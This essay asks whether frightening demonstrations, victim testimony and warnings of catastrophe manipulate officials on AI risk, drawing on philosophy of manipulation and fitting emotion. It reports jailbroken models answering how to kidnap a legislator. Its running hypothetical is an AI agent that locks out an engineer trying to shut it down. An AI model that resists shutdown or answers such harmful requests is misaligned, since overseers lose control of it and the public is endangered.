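# Emotional appeals to officials about AI risk: persuasion or manipulation?

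## The question, the cases and the basic terms

People who want governments to act on the risks of artificial intelligence often try to make officials feel those risks as well as understand them. At a closed session on 22 April 2026, for instance, members of the US House of Representatives typed questions into AI models that lacked the usual safeguards. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee that hosted the session, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and told reporters that it answered in under three seconds, according to the Politico article reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

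Garbarino learned correctly that some models will answer that question, but it is harder to say whether he also came away with an accurate idea of the danger. People committed kidnappings long before AI, and a fast answer on a screen does not show how much easier the crime has become. The same difficulty arises whenever someone tries to alarm officials, who include legislators, ministers, regulators and the staff who prepare decisions for them. Sometimes the alarm helps them understand a risk accurately. When it instead gives them a feeling that the facts do not support, critics call it manipulation.

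### Three kinds of appeal

A demonstration is a staged display or a reported experiment that shows officials what an AI system can do or has done. The April session was one, and AI companies give them too. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that in May 2026 executives of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed the same committee live how the company's Mythos model finds software vulnerabilities.

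Victim testimony comes from people whom an AI product has allegedly harmed, or from their families. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee about his son Adam, who died by suicide at sixteen after months of conversations with the chatbot ChatGPT. Two mothers also testified at the hearing, as did a representative of the American Psychological Association (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

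When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of “gambling with our lives” in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2026). Hajdari (2026) discussed the resignation alongside a new push in Congress to ban such systems outright.

An official can check different things after each kind of appeal. After a demonstration, she can ask for a second run with another model or another question. After testimony, she can ask for the chat logs, though one family's records cannot show how many other families have similar ones. A warning of catastrophe gives her no event to inspect, so she has the least evidence to test a strong feeling against and must judge an argument about the future, and often the standing of the person making it.

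### Vividness, salience and affect

Information is vivid when it is concrete, close and easy to picture. Psychologists mostly use a definition by Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, which Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. Under that definition, vivid information interests us emotionally, prompts mental images, and is close to us in time, in space or through the senses. A kidnapping plan that appears on a screen in front of a possible victim has all of these qualities.

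Salience is how strongly something holds a person's attention compared with other things, so unlike vividness, it depends on the surroundings. One death described at a hearing is salient if the other witnesses talk about market share, and less so if ten families testify in a row. The textbook chapter *How We Use Our Expectations* lists unusual, colourful and moving things as typical examples of what draws attention, and warns that a single unusual event can make people overlook hundreds of ordinary ones when they form a judgment.

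Affect is the good or bad feeling that something evokes and that influences how people judge it. It can be much fainter than fear. An example is the slight unease that most people feel at the words "nerve agent", which they may not notice.

With these terms it is possible to say how a message can move a judgment without adding evidence. An observation is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, puts it this way:

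odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

A committee staff member is estimating how likely it is that AI will help someone carry out a serious attack within five years. She has already read, and believes, a report that models without safeguards explain how to build bombs. She then watches a model do so. She expected to see this whether or not an attack is coming, so the fraction is close to 1 and her estimate should stay about the same. It may well rise anyway, because the scene is now easy to recall and people tend to judge things that come to mind easily to be more common.

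Wording can have a similar effect. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, although both describe the same survival rate. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this example.

Outside the laboratory, though, a vivid demonstration usually also provides evidence. When an official who has only heard second-hand claims about unsafe models types in the question herself, she learns that the claims were not invented. CivAI, a non-profit that has given more than 100 briefings to government and civic groups, describes its live software demonstrations as “incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand”. That is a fair description of what happens on the screen, but the demonstrations do not show how often the same thing happens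 elsewhere or how much harm follows.

Dry information can also mislead, by leaving a real danger unnoticed. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and engineers studied the possible damage while the crew was in orbit. Their key slide was headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the tests behind their damage model. The engineers were using the model to predict damage from an object 640 times larger than anything in its data. (Later analysis put the ratio at 400.) The shuttle broke up on re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

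The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide and not realise that lives were at stake. The engineers' briefing had taken 40 minutes, but the management team heard a three-minute version that left out the uncertainties. The crucial number was at the bottom of the slide, but it had no salience and evoked no affect, and the managers stayed calmer than the evidence justified. A better slide might not have saved the crew, and the Board also blamed schedule pressure and a hierarchy that discouraged engineers from speaking up. Still, the managers could form a badly wrong picture without anyone at NASA lying or frightening anyone.

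### Effective, manipulative, wrong

Persuasion here means offering people reasons and evidence and leaving the decision to their own judgment. Coercion changes their options, usually through a threat so serious that no one could reasonably expect them to refuse. A campaigner persuades a senator by showing her test results, and coerces her by threatening to publish her medical records unless she votes for a bill. Manipulation is a kind of influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion, and philosophers disagree about what else defines it. Influences that are neither include guilt trips, nagging and dressing up for a job interview, though hardly anyone would call the last of these manipulation.

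Arguments about emotional appeals often mix three separate questions. The first is whether an appeal is effective, meaning it changes what officials believe, intend or do. The second is whether it is manipulative, which depends on how it produces that change. The third is whether it is wrong all things considered, which also depends on its consequences, the alternatives and its effects on third parties.

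Experiments can test how well emotional appeals work, and the effects they find are smaller than many campaigners assume. Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments that randomly assigned a total of 7,575 people to a vivid or a plain version of a message. The vivid versions shifted attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation and intentions to act by 0.39. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who got the vivid version was more favourable than about 62% of those who got the plain one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

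Individual studies had produced conflicting results. In one, people who heard a concretely worded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument. In another pair of experiments, vividness raised people's ratings of how persuasive a message was but did not change their attitudes. An advocate who judges a demonstration by the gasps in the room may likewise be mistaking a strong reaction for a change of mind. The pooled figures also need careful interpretation, because many of the participants were students and some of the experiments compared stories with statistics, which changes the evidence as well as the vividness.

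Whether stories or statistics persuade more seems to depend on the setting. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics where emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or a danger to oneself. Statistics had more influence where the threat was mild or fell on other people. AI risk has features of both settings, because its advocates describe a severe threat but an official will usually think of it as something that happens to others. A question about kidnapping members of Congress makes the threat personal to the members who hear it.

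The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation lists tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including heightening a fear that someone already has in order to change her mind. The same entry notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. Both cases involve fear and both may work, so something else must determine whether an appeal is manipulative.

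A finding of manipulation also does not settle whether someone acted wrongly. An FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified. One way to explain this is to treat manipulation as wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. On that view, the interrogator should still choose an honest method if one would work as well, and an advocate who defends manipulating officials because the stakes are enormous has to show that a straightforward briefing would have failed. An appeal can also be honest towards officials and still be wrong, as when a campaign group presses a grieving parent to testify before he is ready.

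So an advocate who defends a frightening video by pointing out that it changed votes has established only that it was effective. Whether the committee should have been shown the video is a separate question, and a critic can't settle it just by pointing out that the video frightened them.

### The case for feeling and the case against

Supporters of emotional appeals argue that officials cannot act on a risk they do not feel. Officials receive more true warnings in a week than anyone could pursue, and it is easy to put off the ones that stir no feeling. The Columbia managers had the number and did not act on it. CivAI says it wants its audiences to gain a “deep, intuitive sense” of what AI can do, on the theory that people who grasp this will make better decisions. Garbarino told Punchbowl News that 95% of his colleagues do not understand what is happening with AI, a remark repeated in Raw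 Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026). He was guessing, and a demonstration had just scared him, but if he is even roughly right, sober memos have not been enough. An official who feels nothing about a real danger has also misjudged it.

Sceptics reply that feeling is a poor guide to policy. Freling (2014) points out that statistics are more reliable than a single anecdote, yet decision makers often give the anecdote more weight. Officials react more strongly to a danger that seems close and concrete, whether or not it is probable or large. This gives a lot of power to whoever runs the demonstration. The organisers of the April session concealed the names of the models, so members could not look up how widely people used them. In May, the company that had built the model also ran the demonstration. Every side can also use this method. A patient whose cancer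 an AI system caught early would move a committee considering strict regulation, but members would learn just as little from her story about the balance of benefits and harms.

The worry about staging is sound, but it also applies to plain briefings, since somebody chose the heading on the Columbia slide too. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice appears that steer people without forcing them, argue that because every presentation pushes people in some direction, choosing the direction on purpose is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a passenger riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He cannot help bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an advocate is not entitled to give officials whichever feeling will win the vote just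 because any briefing will make them feel something.

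## What makes an emotional appeal manipulative

Philosophers have proposed at least seven accounts of manipulation, which disagree even about ordinary cases. An invented example makes them easier to compare.

An advocate wants a legislator to vote for a bill that would make companies test AI models before release. She has ten genuine recordings of one AI agent under test, and she shows him the one that frightens people most. In it, the agent is running a simulated water plant and locks out the engineer who tries to shut it down. The agent does this in most of its test runs. The legislator has already read a report on the test and believes it, so the clip gives him no new facts. She tells him that she chose the clip because it is frightening and that she wants his vote. The agent's behaviour frightens her too.

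Three variations each change one detail of this case. In the first, the clip is unrepresentative because the agent locked the engineer out only once in 200 runs. The advocate knows this but doesn't mention it, the report didn't give the rate, and the legislator can't easily find it out. In the second, the clip is typical, but she hides her purpose by posing as a neutral expert when the bill's sponsors employ her. In the third, she openly asks for his vote but doesn't share the fear. She thinks the lockout is a harmless quirk of the simulator, and she supports the bill because she expects it to protect jobs.

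### Influence that bypasses reason

The view that persuasion works through a person's reasoning and manipulation bypasses it is natural, but taken literally it counts very few things as manipulation. It would include a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such adverts worked as people imagine. It would exclude many guilt trips, because people subjected to them often think hard about what to do. A looser definition counts any influence that works by non-rational means. By that definition, the advocate manipulates the legislator, because her clip adds fear but no facts.

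Graphic smoking warnings are a problem for the looser version, which counts all non-rational influence as manipulation. A photograph of a diseased lung may get a smoker to quit without teaching him anything. On this view, the health ministry has then manipulated him, which few people would say. A defender could accept that and call the manipulation harmless, but she would then need a second theory to distinguish it from the objectionable kind.

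Alternatively, she could count emotions as part of reasoning, so that fear is a rational response to cancer. This is more plausible, but it means that some appeals to fear are rational and others are not, and the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to be how we distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes both points and concludes that the most obvious versions of the account fail.

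In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) adds that ordinary speech is full of non-rational influence. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, and the listener works out which from the delivery. If influencing someone through delivery were enough to count as manipulation, everyone who spoke to the legislator would be manipulating him, even the official who read him the test report in a flat voice.

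### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) quotes their explanation that the target is unaware of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. The advocate in the original case has told the legislator what she is doing and why, so by this definition she does not manipulate him. The definition also explains why officials feel wronged when they later learn who paid for a briefing.

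Klenk's counterexamples include a story by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and all weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. His behavior still looks like manipulation, even though she can see exactly what he is doing.

The best-known political parallel to the advocate's clip is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election. A small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice insinuates that the candidate Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that people often treat the advertisement as a model case of manipulation, although its makers obviously wanted votes against Goldwater.

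A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that Mike and the Daisy advertisement were unfair without being manipulative. Klenk's other argument doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. Suppose the advocate poses as a neutral expert before two legislators, and one of them remembers meeting her at a fundraiser for the bill. On this account she manipulates only the other legislator, though she treated them identically. Klenk also objects that this shifts responsibility onto the target, as if officials could abolish manipulation by being more alert. One could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, but Susser and his colleagues reject that change, and it still wouldn't cover Mike's case.

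### Trickery

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that whether influence is manipulative depends on where the influencer is trying to lead her target. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting, and defines manipulation as trying to move a lever away from that setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on the decision at hand. Desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it, though it is often hard to say how much fear or attention a danger deserves.

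In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays. Jack knows that Jill gives in more easily when she is anxious, so he reminds her that her employer may lay people off. His reminder is true but has nothing to do with the holidays, and he manipulates her by bringing it up. By contrast, it is not manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, even without offering an argument.

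On this account, the smoking warning is not manipulative. Nor is the advocate in the original case manipulating the legislator, provided she thinks he is too calm and expects the clip to raise his fear to the right level. If she expected the clip to raise it well past that level, she would be manipulating him.

Claudia Mills similarly writes that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Barnhill also builds on the idea of falling short of an ideal, but she adds that the lapse must usually go against the target's own interests, or probably do so in the circumstances.

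Barnhill's addition fits private life better than public office. A salesman who frightens a customer into buying a useless alarm makes her worse off. But if a misleading clip frightens a legislator into voting for a bad but popular bill, the vote may improve his chances of re-election, and the people harmed are mostly strangers. If manipulation had to harm the target's own interests, the advocate who misled him would not count as having manipulated him.

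For officials, it is better to drop the condition that manipulation must harm the target's interests, and to treat harm as a separate matter. If the condition referred to the public's interest instead of the legislator's, nobody could manipulate an official into passing a good law, and advocates could clear themselves of manipulation just by believing in their cause.

Cohen objects that people can be manipulated without ending up in a faulty state of mind. He describes a beggar who follows a family and asks the father for money only when he is buying expensive chocolates in front of his children. The father gives in keeping with his own values, and neither his beliefs nor his sympathy is faulty. But the beggar chose a moment when refusing would be embarrassing. An advocate who waited to show her clip until the legislator had just come from his daughter's school play would be doing something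 similar. Her timing might make the danger feel more real to him without distorting it, but he could still resent being approached at that moment.

### Dowding's test

Noggle sets out the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions under which an attempt to persuade someone is certainly not manipulative, though Dowding does not offer them as a definition of manipulation. To meet them, the speaker must offer the reasons that convinced her. She must be trying to reach the truth or a real agreement, which means that she would change her own mind if the other side had the better argument. Any emotion she shows must be genuine, and whatever arouses an emotion in her listener must also have aroused it in her.

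The condition about shared emotions requires the speaker to feel the emotion for the same reasons as the audience. In Noggle's example, a politician fears immigration because he expects immigrants to vote for the other party, but he frightens voters by portraying immigrants as criminals. He and the voters both fear immigration, but for different reasons, so he fails the condition. An advocate who fears mass unemployment would also fail it if she showed officials a clip about biological weapons because that gets a stronger reaction.

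Honest people can fail the test too. Suppose the advocate tells a budget-minded legislator that safety testing will save public money. She believes this but admits that it isn't why she supports the bill. She doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. Paid lobbyists would also struggle to show that they are ready to change their minds, since their employers hire them to hold a position. So an appeal that passes the test is not manipulative, but one that fails it may not be manipulative either. The test's advantage is that an advocate can apply it to herself before the meeting.

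### Pressure and mistakes

In their 1986 work on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. They consider this manipulation because the doctor exerts more pressure than someone who only gives reasons but less than someone who coerces. By this standard, none of the four versions of the advocate's clip is manipulative. She would have to add pressure, such as a hint that her organisation's volunteers might not turn out for the legislator next time.

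Plenty of manipulation involves no pressure, as when someone lists your options in the order most likely to make you choose the first. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Cohen also doubts that the amount of pressure separates manipulation from coercion. A thug who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes coerces you, while a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them does not, even if his offer is harder to refuse.

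Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure does not explain why people use one word for both. In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that both work by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery gives her a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgment, which philosophers call *akrasia*. For instance, a patient might think she ought to refuse a drug but take it anyway to escape an awkward moment.

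In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Noggle leaves open whether his claim about pressure will convince people. Cohen is not convinced, and one of his examples is a couple discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want. The other calls out to the children, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. One parent has pressured the other without anyone making a mistake.

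An advocate could do the same by telling a hall full of the legislator's constituents that he is about to back her bill. In his 1996 paper, Noggle called this "maneuvering" because it changes a person's circumstances rather than his state of mind. The difference is real, but the legislator would probably still say she had manipulated him.

### Carelessness

Klenk thinks manipulation depends on the manipulator's attitude to her method. She wants someone to do, think or feel something, and she chooses her method without caring whether it reveals to him any reasons to do so. She may still care a great deal whether such reasons exist. Klenk's examples are parents and the designers of nudges, who often believe that the behaviour they encourage is good for people but pick whatever method works.

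This is the only account on which the verdict in the original case depends on what "because it frightens" means. If the advocate chose the clip because fear would help the legislator take in what he had only read about, she cares about revealing reasons and does not manipulate him. If she would have shown him anything that scared him, even a clip that explained nothing, then she manipulates him, although the clip is genuine and typical and the bill may be excellent. Many campaigners would find this uncomfortable, because the usual practice is to pick the clip that gets the biggest reaction.

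The account also covers some innocent behaviour. Cohen objects to a related theory by Moti Gorin with the example of a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder at a difficult moment. The person giving it wants her colleague to feel better and isn't thinking about revealing reasons, so Klenk's definition seems to include her. Klenk can accept this, because he uses "manipulation" as a morally neutral word and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. But critics who accuse a campaign of manipulating Congress use the word as a moral criticism.

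### A continuum without a definition

After all these counterexamples, Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, gives up on defining manipulation and treats it as a cluster concept, with a set of typical features, none of them necessary. These include getting into someone's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, concealing what one is doing, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. He thinks the metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects these features. The more of them an act has, and the more strongly, the more manipulative it is, with no sharp cutoff.

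In Cohen's story of Michael and Rachel, Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice that he intends to follow himself. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he puts on an unenthusiastic voice to keep her from guessing his plans. His reasons are good, his motives are kind, and she ends up believing something true, but he is still manipulating her. It is difficult to define manipulation in a way that includes what Michael does without also including choosing a tactful tone.

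The drawback of a continuum is that people sometimes need a cutoff. A parliament writing rules for lobbyists, for example, could not simply ban everything past the midpoint. To get around this, Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. A legislator who feels manipulated can then object that the advocate hid the other 199 runs, without needing a theory of manipulation.

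The argument between Noggle and Cohen continues. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with outside commentaries planned for March 2027.

### How the verdicts change

The table shows whether the advocate manipulates the legislator in each version of the case.

| Account | Original case | Clip is unrepresentative | Purpose is hidden | Fear is not shared |
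|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trickery, or inducing a mistake | No | Yes | Yes, about herself | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | Depends why she wants to frighten him | Yes | Depends why she wants to frighten him | Yes |
| Cluster of features | Slightly | More | More | More |
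| Dowding's test | Passes, if she is open to argument | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The unrepresentative clip is the worst case because it is objectionable on every account except the pressure account, even though all the footage is genuine. The hidden purpose is a different problem. If the clip is typical, the legislator's fear of the agent may be exactly right, but he mistakenly trusts the advocate's choice of clip as he would trust a neutral expert's. Telling him who employs her would correct that mistake but would not fix an unrepresentative clip.

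The last column depends on why she doesn't share the fear. In the example, she is trying to frighten the legislator even though she thinks there is nothing to be afraid of. But suppose she has watched the clip so many times that she no longer feels anything, though she still thinks fear is the right response. By Noggle's standard she does nothing wrong, because she is moving the legislator towards what she takes to be his ideal state. She would fail a strict reading of Dowding's test if she acted frightened, because the emotion would not be genuine. She could avoid this by telling the legislator that the clip scared her the first time she saw it.

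### The sincere advocate who is wrong

Suppose the advocate shows the one-in-200 clip but believes it is typical. Whether she is manipulating the legislator depends on whether we judge her appeal by her beliefs or by the facts.

Noggle judges an appeal by what the advocate believes, for two reasons. First, we judge lying the same way. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong, but he isn't lying. Second, a rule against manipulation is of little use unless people can tell when they are breaking it, and they can check their own intentions more easily than they can find out what is true or fitting. By this standard, a sincere advocate does not manipulate, but one who believes the lockout is rare and hides this does, even if later tests show that it happens all the time.

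Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, judge an appeal by the facts. By this objective standard, an advocate can unknowingly manipulate a legislator by giving him a fear that the evidence does not support. Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes applying this standard and sometimes the other.

The subjective standard makes accusations very hard to prove. Noggle says that to know whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, we would have to know how much anger Smith thought was right, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. A legislator rarely knows these things about an advocate. But he can ask for the records of all 200 runs, which would show that the clip misled him, whatever she believed.

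The standard may also be too lenient. Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty, but many people would still say that he manipulates her. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up fear of a minority is not manipulating anyone, but adds that the racist may be doing something worse. That answer works for racism, where the belief itself is vicious, but less well for an advocate whose only fault is that she never asked how often the lockout happened.

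Marcia Baron's view better explains how a sincere advocate can manipulate. Baron thinks a person can manipulate through a combination of intent and recklessness, by setting out to get her way without taking care over how she does it. An advocate who receives a terrifying clip from a colleague and shows it to a committee without asking any questions about it fits this description.

Recklessness matters even more when a whole organisation produces the clip. A researcher runs the 200 tests and records one lockout. A press officer cuts the footage to 40 seconds, and a lobbyist who has seen nothing else shows it to the legislator in good faith. Perhaps none of the three meant to mislead him. Noggle admits this is a serious difficulty for accounts that rely on the manipulator's beliefs, because dozens of people may work on one political message and it is unclear whose beliefs count. It is better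 to judge an organisation by whether anyone checked how typical the clip was before it reached an official, and the lobbyist's good faith is a weak defence if nobody did.

### How wrong is manipulation?

Some people may hold that manipulation is never justified. Few philosophers agree, partly because of cases like the interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The view is even less plausible when combined with a broad definition of manipulation. If all non-rational influence were manipulation, and manipulation were never justified, it would always be wrong to show a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung to persuade them to quit. A broader definition therefore has to come with a milder moral judgment.

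If manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, some of the wrong remains even when other considerations outweigh it. An advocate who used the one-in-200 clip to pass a law that saved lives would still have a reason to tell the legislator the real rate afterwards. Whether very high stakes outweigh the wrong is a separate question.

If manipulation is instead *prima facie* wrong, it is presumed wrong, but in some settings the presumption disappears and nothing counts against the act. Playwrights work on their audiences' emotions and footballers feint, for example, without wronging anyone. Parmer, in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, distinguishes exceptions, such as the interrogator's, which outweigh a wrong, from exemptions, such as the footballer's, which undercut it. Baron combines the two ideas, holding that some settings exempt manipulation entirely and that outside them it is *pro tanto* wrong.

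Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He points out that people constantly use small manipulations to put each other at ease. He and Noggle disagree less than it seems, because Cohen counts many harmless things as manipulation that Noggle would leave out. Both could object to the advocate who conceals the other 199 runs.

An advocate might argue that politics should be exempt because everyone knows that campaigners choose their most striking material, so a legislator who takes a lobbyist's clip at face value has no grounds to complain. This argument has some merit, since legislators do expect selection and emphasis, and they can call witnesses from the other side.

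But the exemption for games depends on the players having agreed to the rules and bearing most of the consequences of losing. The people who live under the law never agreed to let advocates deceive their representative. And while legislators know that an advocate will pick her best clip, they don't normally expect her to conceal that what it shows happened once in 200 runs.

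## When fear and attention are proportionate to a risk

The advocate who hides 199 uneventful runs makes a single lockout look far more important than it is. The engineers' slide about Columbia did the opposite, making a crucial number look like a detail. Both mistakes can be judged by the standard that an appeal is legitimate when it makes a danger stand out as much as it deserves to.

Noggle (2018), in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*, develops this standard for nudges in health care. He finds little wrong with the many nudges that simply give people more or better information, and concentrates on those that add no information but make something stand out. On the trickery account he favours, such a nudge is manipulative if it makes a fact more salient than its true relevance and importance to the decision warrant, but not if it only highlights something true and important.

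Suppose the legislator believes everything he read in the report on the water plant, but a lobbyist spent the morning telling him what testing would cost, and he can think of nothing else. He learns nothing new from the advocate's clip, but it can change how much weight he gives the lockouts. If he was neglecting them, the clip corrects that. In a vote on copyright in training data, the same clip would be a distraction, even if the footage were typical.

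Attention does not always follow relevance. The philosopher Neil Levy defends nudges partly on the ground that they make considerations salient and dispose people to respond to their real force as reasons. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, answers that a tobacco advertisement can make it salient that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy treats such cases as failures of a mechanism that normally works, but Parmer thinks we would need to know much more about the mechanism to tell a failure from normal operation. Until then, someone has to judge independently how much attention a fact deserves.

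### Fitting emotion

Philosophers apply a similar standard to feelings. An emotion is fitting when its object merits it, as when someone fears something dangerous. Much of the current debate goes back to a 2000 paper by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. They compare the fit of an emotion to the truth of a belief, as Yao (2023) explains in *The good fit*. To fear something is to see it as fearsome, and the fear fits if the thing is fearsome.

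An emotion can be wrong in kind or in size. Fear of a harmless golden retriever is the wrong kind of emotion. Someone who is only slightly ashamed of something very shameful has the right kind but too little of it. Mason argues in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that size involves more than how serious someone thinks a matter is. In one of Mason's examples, Tony correctly sees that something is mildly dangerous, but his fear is still out of proportion because he can't attend to anything else and is desperate to get away from it.

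After a good demonstration, an official could end up like Tony. The official might still put the chance of an attack at 1%, but cancel all his other meetings for a month. Because his estimate hasn't changed, asking for it wouldn't reveal the overreaction, though his diary might.

D'Arms and Jacobson define the dangerous as whatever is likely enough and bad enough to merit “complete and immediate attention”. A charging dog merits that kind of attention, but a risk that may take ten years to materialise probably merits steady concern and funding. An advocate who makes officials panic about such a risk may therefore have aroused the wrong kind of emotion, even if the risk is large.

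Whether an emotion fits a risk is also a separate question from whether it is useful. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, mentions a scuba diver who panics. She may have good reason to be afraid, but panic won't get her safely to the surface. Campaigners are more likely to face the reverse case, where an exaggerated fear would be useful. If officials would pass a good bill only out of terror, that would be a reason to want them terrified, but it wouldn't make the danger any greater.

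D'Arms and Jacobson describe a related error, the "moralistic fallacy" of inferring that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. A widowed parent may need to hold back her grief for the sake of her children, but the grief still fits her loss. Likewise, a critic who shows that a frightened committee wrote a bad law has not shown that the committee was too frightened.

Advocates often leave it unclear which claim they are making. When Greta Thunberg told the audience at Davos in 2019 “I want you to panic”, she could have meant that panic fits the climate crisis, that it would get results, or that a decent person would feel it. Ferguson thinks she was also simply demanding that people feel afraid. He compares her with the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that we have a duty to seek out fear for future generations because their fate doesn't move us by itself. Ferguson interprets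 this as a duty to imagine the harm and then reconsider one's feelings. An advocate can openly ask an official to do that, and the official can do it conscientiously and still not be moved.

An official can also be calm without underestimating a danger. Mason points out that resentment of a minor offence tends to fade over ten years, even if the person still thinks the offence was just as serious. D'Arms and Jacobson describe a brave warrior who feels no fear in a battle he must not lose, although the situation merits fear. Similarly, a cybersecurity chief who has dealt with attacks for a decade may feel very little fear and still do everything right.

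Yao doubts that anyone can decide which emotions fit without making moral judgments, because having fitting emotions depends on caring about the right things. If she is right, two officials could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much fear is fitting, because one cares more about future generations.

### What feelings can reveal

In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, the philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further and holds that people need emotions to judge whether a risk is acceptable. She starts from research by the psychologist Paul Slovic. He and his colleagues found that laypeople's estimates of how many deaths a technology causes each year came close to experts' estimates, but the two groups disagreed about how risky the technology was. Experts mostly meant annual deaths by "risk," while laypeople also considered whether those at risk had chosen it, whether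 the same people got the benefits, and whether the harm would come all at once in a catastrophe. Slovic's team eventually listed 18 such considerations.

Roeser argues that many of these considerations are morally relevant and that emotions help people notice them. Indignation can alert someone that a company has imposed a risk on people without asking them, and sympathy can alert someone that the poorest will bear most of that risk. A cost-benefit analysis that multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results can leave out both.

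She also cites Antonio Damasio's work on patients with a certain kind of brain damage. They score as well on intelligence tests as they did before the damage and still know that lying is wrong, but they no longer feel emotions. In everyday life they behave inconsiderately, and in a gambling experiment they took risks that other people refused. This is some evidence that people need feelings to make good decisions, but it doesn't show that stronger feelings improve decisions or that the fear someone gets from a 40-second clip matches the risk.

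Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead and that fear is one of the harder cases. Fear of flying often persists however many safety statistics people see. But scientists worried more than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, presumably because they knew more about it. When a feeling rests on a factual mistake, she wants people to correct it with facts presented in a way they can connect with emotionally.

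In a shorter essay, *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, Roeser blames the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 partly on a failure of imagination. Experts had proposed higher barriers against the sea, but a tsunami large enough to require them seemed too unlikely. The example supports her, though we are judging it in hindsight. Officials can imagine many more disasters than they can afford to protect against, and imagining them vividly isn't enough to decide which ones to prepare for.

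Her critics similarly think that feelings in general follow the image of a harm more closely than its likelihood. The psychology article *Risk Perception and Affect* distinguishes risk as feelings, our instinctive reactions to danger, from risk as analysis, which uses logic and scientific deliberation. Relying on these instinctive reactions is called the affect heuristic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns of "probability neglect", in which strong emotion leads people to ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is. Sunstein (2010), in *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, adds that simple moral intuitions about risk usually work well but go wrong when people apply them outside the situations they suit.

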